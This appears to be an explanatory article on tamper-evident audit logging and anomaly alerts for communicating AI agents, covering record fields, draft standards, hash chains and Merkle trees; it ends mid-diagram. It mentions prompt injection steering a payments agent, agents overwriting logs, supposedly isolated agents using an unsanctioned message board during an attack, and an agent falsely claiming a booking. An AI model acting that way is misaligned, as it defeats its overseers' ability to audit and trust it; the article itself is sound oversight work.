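# Tamper-evident logging and anomaly alerts for communication between AI agents

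## Agents that pass work to one another, and why their records matter

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads its input, picks an action such as searching the web or executing code, gets the result, and picks again until it finishes the task. Many organisations now run several agents that send one another requests, results and files. Tamper-evident logging records those exchanges so that any later change to the record is detectable. Anomaly alerting compares new exchanges with the usual ones and notifies someone when the pattern changes.

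Computer security has relied on tamper-evident logging and anomaly alerts for decades. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner argue in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) that AI agents now take the kind of consequential, disputable actions that once came only from human operators and cloud services. According to Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026), tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% of agents' tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

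### Harnesses, delegations and channels

A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives the model its input, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, points out that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. The harness usually also writes the record of the run. This becomes a problem in a dispute because, as Dai, Yang and colleagues stress in *Hearsay* (2026), whoever examines the run afterwards did not observe it and has only the harness's record.

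Delegation is one agent giving another a task and some authority to carry it out. That authority distinguishes delegation from merely dividing up a job. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress this distinction in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, noting that a delegator also passes on responsibility, so someone has to be accountable for the outcome. A lead agent can delegate to its subordinates, equals can delegate to each other, and delegations can form chains, from A to B to C. Long chains particularly worry Tomašev and colleagues because current models tend to comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so a small misreading at the top can pass unchallenged through every agent below.

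Agents often misread the instructions they receive from other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans research and starts subagents to search in parallel. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early on, the lead agent sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. A reader could have seen where the work went wrong from the delegated instruction, but not from the final answer.

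A channel is any medium through which one agent's output can become another agent's input, whether or not anyone intended it to. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists several that designers choose deliberately. A subagent can return its result to the agent that started it. Long-lived workers can claim tasks from a common queue. Agents can publish messages to a bus, a router that forwards each message to the agents subscribed to its topic. Agents can also all read and write one shared store, without a coordinator. A product may mix these patterns. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents report back to their caller, while the members of an "agent team" message each other directly and share a task list.

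The choice of channel affects how hard it is to reconstruct events later. A returned result has an obvious sender and receiver. On a bus, one event can set off a cascade across five agents, and Anthropic warns that understanding the cascade takes careful logging and correlation. In a shared store, an agent can leave a note that another picks up an hour later, and a log that covers only messages will miss the exchange. Agents may also use channels nobody planned. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board during an attack on the company Hugging Face that July.

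### An example with five roles

Suppose a firm runs five agents to develop its web shop: a planner, a researcher, a coder, a reviewer and a payments agent. The firm wants the shop to display prices in foreign currencies. The system's design lets the agents pass work to one another along six routes.

| Sender and receiver | What passes between them |
| :- | :- |
| Planner to researcher | A request to find a supplier of exchange rates |
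| Researcher to planner | A list of suppliers with their prices |
| Planner to coder | An instruction to build the converter on the chosen supplier's data |
| Coder to reviewer | The finished code, for checking |
| Reviewer to planner | An approval or a list of faults |
| Planner to payments | An instruction to pay the supplier's subscription |

An agent pair consists of a sender and a receiver, so planner to coder and coder to planner are different pairs. Each of the five agents could send to four others, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The firm permits six of them, so the other 14 should never occur. For *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible pairs, so the number grows fast. Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Counting the lead agent, that gives 51 × 50 = 2,550 possible pairs.

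A communication graph shows agents as points, with an arrow between each pair observed communicating. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) detects anomalies using two versions of such a graph, which also includes the agents' tools. The static version contains every path the system's design allows, and the dynamic version contains the interactions that took place during a run. An arrow that appears only in the dynamic graph is worth checking. *SentinelAgent* also notes that real systems often do not enforce limits on which agent may use which tool, so a list of permitted paths may describe the design without restricting what the agents do.

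In the five-role example, researcher to payments is probably the most dangerous of the fourteen unlisted pairs. The researcher reads web pages written by strangers, and one of those pages could contain a prompt injection, which is text crafted so that a model treats it as an instruction. The payments agent can spend money, and a direct route from the researcher would bypass the planner. The pair exists even without messages if the researcher saves its notes in a folder that the payments agent reads. Other unlisted pairs are less worrying. For example, a receipt sent from payments to planner would more likely point to a design oversight than to an attack.

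### Debugging traces and audit records

Most teams that run agents already keep a trace, a step-by-step record of the model's outputs and tool calls, to help them fix problems in the system. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added full tracing in production. Everyone involved wanted the agents to work, so nobody had a reason to forge an entry.

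An audit record is a structured entry recording what happened, when, where, by whom and with what result. It must convince someone who was not there and may not trust the operator. But current tracing products, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, are designed for logs that their owner can edit and that a single party both writes and reads. In their example, one organisation's agent delegates a task to another organisation's agent, harm follows, and the two organisations disagree about whether anyone authorised the action. Neither has much reason to accept a trace from the other's database.

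The two kinds of record can start from the same events, but an audit adds a prior agreement about what the record must settle. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, holds that a statement such as "our agent is safe" cannot be checked, however good the logs are. A checkable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. "The planner authorised every payment in March" comes close, once the firm has said what counts as authorisation and whose records show it. When several agents are involved, someone also has to make their separate records fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents.

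### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log's reliability involves at least three separate properties, which people often group together under the word "tamper-proof." Integrity means that nothing was changed after it was written, completeness means that nothing was left out, and truth means that what the log describes really happened.

The five-role firm's log could fail in any one of three ways without failing in the other two. If an employee edits the planner's instruction from "pay 100 euros" to "pay 900 euros" a week later, the log has lost its integrity. If the harness never records a second payment, the log is incomplete, even though every entry may still be genuine and unaltered. If the harness records an approval from the reviewer on a day when the reviewer never ran, the entry is false from the start, so comparing the log with an earlier copy will not expose it.

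Zhao borrows from financial auditing the distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded), and illustrates it with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and passes every integrity check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own log, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The integrity check cannot distinguish these cases because it covers only the entries submitted for checking.

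Log records can go missing without bad intent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measures a system in which simultaneous writes to the log silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Those rates apply only to that implementation, but a firm with five agents appending to one file should still be concerned about losing records. Sending all entries through a single writing process avoids this kind of loss.

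Much of what agents write describes their own work, and these descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked". The log can record that message correctly even if the airline's database contains no reservation, so the entry is not reliable evidence of a booking. A harness can also write false entries. When Dai and colleagues made one do so, its own integrity check still passed.

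Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. Their recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that every event will reach it.

### Hashes and signatures

Integrity is the property that cryptography handles best, and the basic tool is the cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a sequence of bytes of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in *Agent Flight Recorder*, always returns 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character gives an output with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so Zhao describes a hash as a fingerprint. An auditor who noted an entry's hash in March can recompute it in October to check whether any byte has changed. The hash also changes if a program saves the same entry with its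 fields in a different order, so Bindschaedler and colleagues fix one exact encoding before hashing. Computing a hash takes no secret, so anyone who edits an entry can recompute its hash too, and the comparison helps only if the old hash is somewhere the editor cannot reach. Hash chains, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, extend the same check to the order of a whole log.

A digital signature relies on two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. To sign an entry, software typically hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches that exact entry, but cannot use that key to sign a different one. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the private key signed the entry, but not that its content is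 correct or that the signer signed everything it should have. If the harness holds the private key, it can sign a false entry as easily as a true one, and so can anyone who takes control of the harness.

### Who might want to alter a log

Bindschaedler and colleagues model an intruder who takes over the agent's machine and can then edit, delete or reorder log entries, or show different versions of the log to different readers. A verifier with an outside commitment or copy made before the takeover can detect changes to the entries it covers. The design cannot show that entries written after the takeover are trustworthy, because the intruder then controls the recorder.

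The operator is harder to guard against because it owns the machines, usually holds the keys, and can alter the log without breaking in. It may also have a motive. For example, a firm whose payments agent paid the wrong supplier might prefer a log showing that the supplier's agent asked for the money. Checks that the operator runs on itself do little for an outsider, who needs evidence that the operator could not have rewritten.

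The less familiar group is the agents themselves. The coder in the example runs commands on a computer. If its log is an ordinary file on that computer, the coder may be able to overwrite it, either because of an injected instruction or while freeing disk space. In systems where agents share a written ledger of tasks and plans, He and colleagues raise a related problem. A malicious or merely misinformed agent can insert misleading entries, and other agents then base later decisions on them. That ledger is working memory and not an audit log, but any log that agents can write to freely would have the same weakness.

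### Why logs need alerts, and alerts need logs

Even a perfectly preserved log cannot stop an incident if nobody reads it. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Better protection of the log would not have shortened the exposure. Something has to examine the entries as they arrive, so the *Singapore Consensus* advises organisations that deploy agents to run monitoring and alerting on their audit data.

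Alerts also depend on complete and trustworthy records. Suppose an alert fires because the researcher has contacted the payments agent for the first time. The person who receives it needs to know what the message contained, what the researcher had read just before, and whether a payment followed. If those entries are missing, or if the researcher could have changed them, the person has reason to worry but little reliable evidence of what happened.

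Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would soon find the storage and processing impractical. They recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-risk deployments, and they point to network security, where engineers learned to sample perhaps one packet in a thousand. Sampling works for measuring traffic volume, but it would probably miss a first contact between two agents, such as a single message from a research agent to a payments agent. A more promising way to save storage and processing is to keep a short entry for every exchange, with sender, receiver, channel and time, and to store full contents only where the risk justifies it. Anthropic already does something similar for privacy reasons, monitoring its agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions but not the contents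 of individual conversations.

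## What is recorded about each exchange, and where it is captured

A short entry for every exchange helps only if investigators can use it to answer questions after an incident. Suppose the five-role firm's planner tells the coder to build the currency converter. Investigators may later want to know which copy of the coder got the job, what it could access, and what the planner had read beforehand. A full record of that delegation could look like this.

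| Field | Value |
| :- | :- |
| Record ID | planner-412, entry 412 in the planner's log |
| Event type | Delegation |
| Sender | Role planner, instance planner-2, software version 3.1 |
| Receiver | Role coder, instance coder-5, software version 3.4 |
| Channel | Message broker, topic "build" |
| Workflow and task | Workflow currency-prices, task 88 |
| Parent events | planner-398 (the firm's request for foreign prices) and planner-411 (the researcher's list of suppliers) |
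| Delegated authority | Edit the shop's currency folder and run its tests until 17:00; no payments and no further delegation |
| Policy decision | Allowed by the rule "planner to coder", policy version 14 |
| Human approval | Not required |
| Content hash | SHA-256 hash of the full instruction, which the firm stores separately |
| Time sent | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11.480 UTC |
| Result | Delivered to coder-5 |
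| Recorder | The message broker |

Much of this is ordinary audit practice, and NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes similar basic requirements. The parent events and the delegated authority matter more with agents than with most older software, because an agent decides during a run which other agents to ask and what to let them do.

Each record needs separate entries for the agent's role and its instance. If the firm runs six coders and one reads a web page containing injected text, a record that names only "coder" doesn't show which of the six read it. The name is also only a claim until something verifies it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard format for agent logs, grades that verification from L0, where the agent has no cryptographic identity, to L4, where both sides have authenticated each other and check for revoked identities.

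When the broker writes this entry, the only result available is "delivered". The finished code goes in a later record that lists planner-412 as its parent, because adding it to the original entry would alter the log.

People who had built software on the March version of the format pointed out that a log written entirely after the action could satisfy it without giving any evidence that a policy check had taken place beforehand. Sharif's August version therefore requires each record to include a label showing whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. The recorder supplies this label itself, so an outside timestamp makes it much more convincing. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the August version also requires a record before every delegation and every payment.

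### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, describes each agent action in eight fields:

- Intent is the tool call that the model proposed, with its arguments.
- Policy evaluation lists the guardrails (automatic checks) that examined the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version.
- Human approval names anyone who authorised the action and includes the prompt that person saw.
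- Execution is the exact command or request that ran.
- Effects are the returned value, the change in state or the error.
- Context provenance lists the documents and earlier tool outputs the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or a production environment.
- Code provenance gives hashes of the agent's software and tools.
- Delegation provenance identifies the agent that asked for the work, the matching entry in that agent's log, and the authority it passed on.

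Separate fields for intent and execution show when the harness ran something other than what the model proposed. Context provenance helps when the command was right but the agent ran it in production instead of a test environment.

Delegation provenance connects one agent's log to another's. The coder's entry contains the hash of the planner's entry, so an investigator who starts from a bad change to the shop's code can follow the link back to the planner's instruction. If someone altered the planner's entry later, its hash would no longer match the one in the coder's entry. When the two agents belong to different organisations, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend adding a token in which the delegating side signs the scope of the authority it grants. Without one, the receiving side could record more authority than it was given.

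Besides testing tamper detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured whether these fields make logs easier to search. They planted failures in simulated agent logs, including a prompt injection that led to a destructive action, and compared the precision of field lookups and plain text search. Precision here means the share of returned entries that answer the question.

A text search for the guardrail check on the destructive action returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, for a precision of 0.013. The text search could only check whether an agent had delegated the action by looking for the word "delegation", so it matched all 13 delegation events. Only one was relevant, for a precision of 0.077. Field lookups had a precision of 1.0 on both questions and missed no relevant entries.

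The gap is mostly due to how badly keyword search handles structured data. A competent investigator with ordinary logs in JSON (a common text format for structured data) would also filter them by field. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that they compared their system with plain logging rather than a mature audit system, and that they wrote both the failures and the queries. The scores are also perfect as soon as the fields are in place, before any hash chain is added. The fields take little storage, though. Switching from plain JSON to the structured format increased an entry from 272 to 476 bytes.

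Delegation provenance is the least tested of the eight fields. The researchers replayed five real runs of a coding agent to check the recorder's speed, but none of the 38 events in those runs was a delegation.

### Draft standards

Sharif's draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after six months. It has no official standing yet. The August version has twelve mandatory fields, and a delegation record must also give the receiving agent's ID and trust level and a hash of the task description. Constraints on the receiver are optional, so a valid record can omit the scope of its authority.

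Its parent field is also less useful than the Flight Recorder's. The field must point to the previous record in the same session, whether or not that record caused the new one, and it must be empty in a session's first record. When an agent splits into parallel paths, its delegation record must reference the new session, though the draft defines no field for this. A reader of the planner's log could use that reference to find the coder's session, but someone starting from the coder's log, where the harm is more likely to show, would have to search every other log for a mention of that session.

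*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual draft, proposes including the links in the requests themselves. Each request would carry an ID for the whole workflow, the ID of the preceding event, the acting agent, the party it acts for, the chain of delegation so far and a reference to the current permissions.

Their sample records happen to show why each record needs a field for scope. In one, an agent uses a permission to write to a calendar. In the next, the same agent gives a subagent permission to send email, though the first record doesn't list that permission. The samples are only illustrations, but in a real log an auditor would have to ask whether the record of a grant was missing or the agent had given away a permission it never had.

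*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a smaller record for messages between agents, containing the sender, the recipient, the policy that applied, and hashes of the message and its context. None of these four designs has a separate field for the channel, although a tool name sometimes reveals it. An organisation that wants alerts about new channels will have to add that field.

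### What current protocols and telemetry carry

Agent2Agent (A2A), now at version 1.0, is a protocol for messages between agents. It gives each conversation a context ID and each piece of work within it a task ID. An auditor can use these IDs to link records, but only across one hop. According to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, a broker that passes work to a second broker gets back a new context ID and task ID, and only the first broker keeps the mapping between the old and new IDs. To trace a chain from planner to coder to reviewer, an investigator would need that mapping from each delegating agent.

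A conversation's stored history is not a substitute for an audit log. In MuleSoft's product, it leaves out tool calls, keeps roughly the latest 200 messages and expires after 24 hours by default. A message can also list tasks from other conversations, and the broker then adds the contents of those tasks to the agent's input. A record should list those tasks as parents too, because the message text alone would not show where the agent got the information.

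A2A handles identity better. Each agent publishes a card describing what it does and how to reach it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents that in version 1.0 the card can be digitally signed. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes an unsigned card as "a suggestion". The signature covers only the card, so an auditor still needs evidence that the agent on the card sent a particular message.

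Version labels can also mislead. MuleSoft requires the method name SendMessage under version 1.0, while a sample request in Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* uses message/stream under what Solace also calls version 1. According to the Agentic AI Foundation guide, a request with no version header counts as version 0.3. A recorder that extracts fields from messages should therefore store the version and product with those fields.

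The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. Each request carries an ID that matches it to its response. This is enough to log a tool call, but it does not show who delegated the task behind the call. If a firm offers one agent to another as an MCP tool, the delegation looks like any other tool call. Sharif has proposed MCPS, a companion layer that would add agent identities and signed messages to MCP traffic.

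OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces, divides a run into spans, each a timed record of one operation. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the agent, the model, the tool and the number of tokens. A2A's guidance for enterprises recommends, but does not require, that agents pass trace IDs to one another in a standard web header called W3C Trace Context, so that spans from different agents join into one trace. An agent that drops the header therefore still complies. Kühlewind and Birkholz say the header could be a basis for audit but needs to be extended with identity, delegation and authorisation. A firm already using OpenTelemetry could add those as its own attributes, provided its partners agree on the names.

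### Where to capture the exchange

The fields an entry can hold depend on where the recorder sits. Four places are common.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Harness | The model's input, its proposed tool calls, their results and the current task | Actions that bypass it, such as those of a script the agent started earlier |
| Message broker or gateway | Sender, receiver, task ID and usually the content of every message it routes | Direct connections, shared files and what the receiver does next |
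| Network | Which machines connected, when, and how much data passed, even on unplanned routes | Encrypted content, exchanges within one machine, and which of several agents on a machine was involved |
| Operating system | Processes started, files read or written, connections opened | The task, the authority behind it, and events on other companies' servers |

If the researcher agent saves a note in a folder and the payments agent reads it an hour later, no single log records the exchange. The broker has no record because no message passed through it, and network monitoring captures nothing if both agents run on one machine. The two harnesses may each log a file operation, and the operating system records a write by one process and a read by another. Someone still has to match the write to the read by file and time to establish that the researcher agent communicated with the payments agent.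 Identical content hashes would make the match much firmer.

The harness and the broker are the natural places to start, since only they have information about the task and the authority. Operating-system or network capture produces far more data that is far less meaningful, so it probably makes most sense around the agents that can do the most damage, which in the example means on the payments agent's machine.

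Sharif recommends that, from trust level L2 upwards, a component other than the agent write the records and sign them with its own key. The draft argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. This arrangement protects the records from a misbehaving agent, but the firm that runs the component may have plenty of incentive to tamper with them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that users, agents and outside services each record their own side of an interaction, but acknowledge that this design fails if a service refuses to record or if all the parties collude.

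### Putting events in order

Timestamps from different machines can put events in the wrong order because the machines' clocks disagree. Sharif's draft requires an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, but in its own sample payment session, the approval and the payment are only 10 milliseconds apart. Their order is reliable because one gateway recorded both. If two machines had recorded them, a clock error too small to trigger the alert could have put the payment before its approval.

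A logical counter avoids clocks by numbering entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Flight Recorder uses one, and sends concurrent events through a single writing process that numbers each event. This works well within one log, although the numbers show the order in which events reached the recorder, which may not be the order in which they happened. Numbers from different logs can't be compared, because entry 412 in the planner's log may be older or newer than entry 90 in the coder's.

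Parent links supply the missing order between logs. The coder cannot receive an instruction before the planner sends it, so the sending comes first whatever the clocks show. But links order only the events they connect. Suppose the planner sends the coder an instruction and then asks the researcher to recheck a price, and the coder and researcher finish at about the same time. Each result comes after its own request, but neither depends on the other, so the workflow doesn't determine which result comes first. Computer scientists call this a partial order. A log that lists the two results one after the other shows only one of two equally valid sequences, and a reader may mistake that sequence for cause and effect.

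A vector clock makes the difference explicit by having each agent keep a list of counters, one for every agent. An agent increments its own counter at every event, attaches the whole list to each message it sends, and keeps the higher value in each position when it receives one. The example runs as follows, with the counters in the order planner, coder, researcher and all starting at zero.

| Event | Vector clock |
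| :- | :- |
| Planner instructs coder | (1, 0, 0) |
| Planner asks researcher | (2, 0, 0) |
| Coder receives the instruction | (1, 1, 0) |
| Coder finishes | (1, 2, 0) |
| Researcher receives the request | (2, 0, 1) |
| Researcher finishes | (2, 0, 2) |

One event came before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. The instruction at (1, 0, 0) therefore precedes the coder's result at (1, 2, 0). Each of the two results, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), has a higher counter than the other in some position, so they are concurrent. The Flight Recorder instead marks concurrent events with an optional tag. A vector clock needs one counter per agent, so every record in a run with 51 agents would need 51 counters. Vector clocks also miss any influence that travels through an unrecorded channel.

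Brömme prefers a gateway that assigns sequence numbers to all events, and warns against taking the order from a public blockchain, where fees, batching and delays affect which record appears first. A gateway's numbers give everyone the same sequence to refer to. Brömme acknowledges that the links still show only a declared dependency and do not prove that one message caused another.

### One fixed encoding

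Reordering a record's fields changes its hash, as do other differences that don't affect its meaning. For example, one program may write an amount as 100 and another as 100.0, and an accented letter can be encoded as one character or as a plain letter followed by an accent. Any of these differences would make a hash check report tampering where none took place.

Canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one way to write each record. Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format with fixed rules for the order of fields and the form of numbers. Sharif accepts only the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sets similar rules for JSON text. Both encodings accept either form of an accented letter, so the recorder must choose one before encoding. Brömme adds that transcripts, screenshots and attachments need their own rules, including one for hashing a document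 after redaction.

CBOR and JSON both work, but they produce different hashes for the same record. If the planner's firm uses CBOR and the coder belongs to a partner that uses JSON, the partner has to store the parent hash exactly as received. To check the link, a verifier must encode the planner's record in CBOR. Each record should therefore include its encoding and the version of its field list.

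### Whether to keep contents and reasoning

An investigator generally wants the full text of a message. If the researcher's report contained an injected instruction, the sender, receiver and time would show the instruction's path but not its content. If the log stores only a hash of the message, the investigator also needs a saved copy of the text to check against it.

However, messages may contain customer data, trade secrets or passwords, and a log that holds them all becomes an attractive target. Sharif's format bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record. Teams that need this data must keep it in a separate store with its own access controls, where they can also encrypt it. Records without contents also take much less storage. Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 of them a day would need only 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year.

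Hashing does not remove the privacy problem entirely. If the planner's message is always "pay 100 euros to" one of ten known suppliers, anyone with the log can hash all ten sentences and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that outsiders can also learn about a workflow from the links: its rough size from the trace ID, its organisation from the parent IDs, and its earlier participants, by name or pseudonym, from the delegation chain. They suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when a request leaves the organisation.

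Recording model reasoning, the text that some models write before they act, is more contentious. It could show that the coder treated a sentence on a web page as an order, which the tool call alone would not reveal. Bindschaedler and colleagues still exclude it, arguing that its form varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. The reasoning of an outside partner's agent may never be available, since the A2A specification lets agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts or plans. Sharif includes an optional hash of the reasoning, but the hash has little value unless someone also keeps the text.

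There is a strong case for leaving a model's reasoning out of the permanent record, but less reason to rule out keeping it temporarily. The reasoning a model writes may not match what actually led to the action, so an auditor should not treat it as proof of why the agent acted, but an investigator can use it to decide where to look. A firm whose contract permits it could keep its riskiest agents' reasoning for a few weeks in a restricted store, linked by record ID, and rely on the proposed action, the executed action and the result to establish what happened.

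## How hash chains and Merkle trees reveal changes to a log

A separate hash for each record could expose edits, but anyone who deletes a record can delete its hash too, and the remaining records will still match their hashes. A hash chain solves this problem by making each hash depend on all the records before it.

### Building a hash chain

The recorder begins with a fixed start value, such as a string of zeros. It appends the first record to this value and hashes the result to get the log's first head. For each later record, it appends the record to the current head and hashes the result to get the new head. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the rule as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where Cᵢ is the new head, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous head, Xᵢ is the new record, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining end to end.

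Four records from the five-role firm would give this chain.

| Record | Content | Head after the record |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Researcher to planner: supplier A charges 100 euros a month | Head 1 = H(start value ‖ record 1) |
| 2 | Planner to payments: pay supplier A 100 euros | Head 2 = H(head 1 ‖ record 2) |
| 3 | Planner to coder: build the converter on supplier A's data | Head 3 = H(head 2 ‖ record 3) |
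| 4 | Coder to reviewer: finished code for checking | Head 4 = H(head 3 ‖ record 4) |

Suppose the log stores each head next to its record, and an employee later changes the payment in record 2 from 100 euros to 900. An auditor recomputes every head from the start value and compares the results with the stored heads. Whether this reveals the change depends on how much else the employee changes.

| Check | Employee changes record 2 only | Employee also replaces head 2 | Employee also replaces heads 2, 3 and 4 |
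| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Stored head 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stored head 2 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stored head 3 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Stored head 4 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Copy of the original head 4, kept elsewhere | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Each time the employee replaces a head, the first failure moves one record later. If the employee replaces every head through the end of the log, the only remaining evidence is a copy of an old head that the employee couldn't reach.

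In Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, each record contains the hash of the previous record, and the log stores no separate heads. If someone edits record 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 3, but an edit to the last record causes no mismatch because no later record contains its hash.

Privacy law sometimes requires a firm to delete a record, which would break the chain. Sharif's March draft replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash, so that a verifier can accept the mismatch. But an intruder who can write to the log could also use a tombstone to disguise an unauthorized deletion. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids the mismatch by storing the full content of each event separately. Its chain covers only a short record of each event, which includes the tool's name, the time and a hash of the content. The firm can therefore delete the content and still verify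 the rest.

### Cutting off the end or rewriting everything

An employee can hide record 4 by cutting it off the end of the log, because records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. The page on PyPI (the public index of Python software) for *awdit*, a small logging tool, warns that someone who has just done something wrong would want to make exactly this edit. *awdit* therefore keeps the latest head in a second file beside the log. This helps only if the employee can't also write to the second file.

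A closing record can show that a finished session is missing its end. Sharif's format closes each session with a count of the records and a hash computed over all the links. Cutting off the end removes the closing record too, so the auditor can see that it is missing. But a crash also leaves a session without a closing record, and Sharif tells monitoring systems to add a substitute labelled as crash recovery, so an auditor should check that the agent really crashed. The employee could also write a new closing record for the shortened log, unless it needs a signature that the employee can't produce.

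Rewriting the whole chain takes only a little more computing than cutting off its end. Sharif estimates that encoding and hashing one record takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that rate, recomputing a chain of a million records would take roughly two minutes, and the new chain would pass every internal check.

A customer can't tell from a log file alone whether it was altered, because the vendor could have recomputed every hash before handing it over. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package that writes each agent action as one line, with a hash of the line before. PyPI's *halo-record* page says that any party can verify that the log was never altered, without trusting whoever produced it, but this is true only if the customer has something besides the file to check it against. For example, a head that the customer received last month would reveal any later change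 to the records it covers.

Signing the heads stops people without the private key from rewriting the log, since they can't sign the new heads. They can still cut records off the end. If they delete record 4, the recorder's signature on head 3 remains valid. An operator who holds the key can rewrite the log and sign the new heads. To detect either change, the auditor needs a recent head from outside the operator's control, such as one kept in write-once storage or by an outside witness.

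### Keys that change after every record

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a scheme that protects old records from an intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log. Cryptographers call this protection forward security. The scheme relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the right secret key can compute or check.

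An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the procedure. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine first agree on a secret key, key 1. For each record, the logging machine then does the following:

1. It encrypts the record with a second key derived from the current secret key.
2. It adds the encrypted record to the hash chain.
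3. It uses the current secret key to compute a MAC for the new head, and stores this tag with the record.
4. It hashes the current secret key to get the next one, and erases the old one.

Suppose an intruder takes over the payments agent's machine after record 4. The machine now holds only key 5. To change record 2, the intruder would need keys 2, 3 and 4 to make new tags for records 2 to 4. Getting key 4 from key 5 would mean reversing the hash function. The trusted machine still has key 1, so it can hash forward to keys 2, 3 and 4 and detect that an altered record no longer matches its tag.

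The intruder can still delete records 3 and 4. But a valid closing record straight after record 2 would need key 3, which no longer exists on the machine. When the trusted machine receives the log, it will find no valid closing record. Until the log closes, though, a shortened copy looks the same as an unaltered log that has only reached record 2.

The scheme does not protect anything written after the intrusion. The intruder holds key 5 and can write false records with valid tags from record 5 onward. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder could leave the real intrusion out of the log and add entries about a fake one hours later. Investigators would then date the intrusion too late and trust records that the intruder had written. If the intruder arrives before the machine has erased the key for the latest record, the intruder can forge that record too.

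The design also depends on erasing every copy of the old keys. On a rented virtual machine, a backup snapshot of memory could contain key 1 long after the recorder has deleted it. The trusted machine is also a risk, because it holds key 1 and anyone who controls it could forge the entire log. If the five-role firm runs both machines, the scheme protects the firm from intruders but gives a business partner no protection from the firm.

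Schneier and Kelsey designed the scheme for devices that are rarely online, such as electronic wallets. If the connection is fast, reliable and constant, they recommend sending each record to the trusted machine immediately. Most agents run in data centres with such a connection, so sending records away immediately is usually simpler. Forward-secure keys are more useful for agents on laptops or in sandboxes, where records may wait for hours before leaving the machine.

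### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Checking a single record in a hash chain is slow. To show that record 2 belongs to a log of a million records, the operator has to supply every later record, or at least its hash, so the auditor can recompute the chain up to the latest head. With 32-byte hashes, the proof for a randomly chosen record would average about 16 megabytes.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing records in pairs. With eight records, the recorder hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then hashes h1 and h2 together, h3 and h4 together, and so on, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. This last hash, the root, serves as the head of the log.

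```
                       root
                /               \
           h1-4                   h5-8*
          /     \                /     \
      h1-2*      h3-4        h5-6       h7-8
      /   \      /   \       /   \      /   \
    h1    h2   h3    h4*   h5    h6   h7    h8
```
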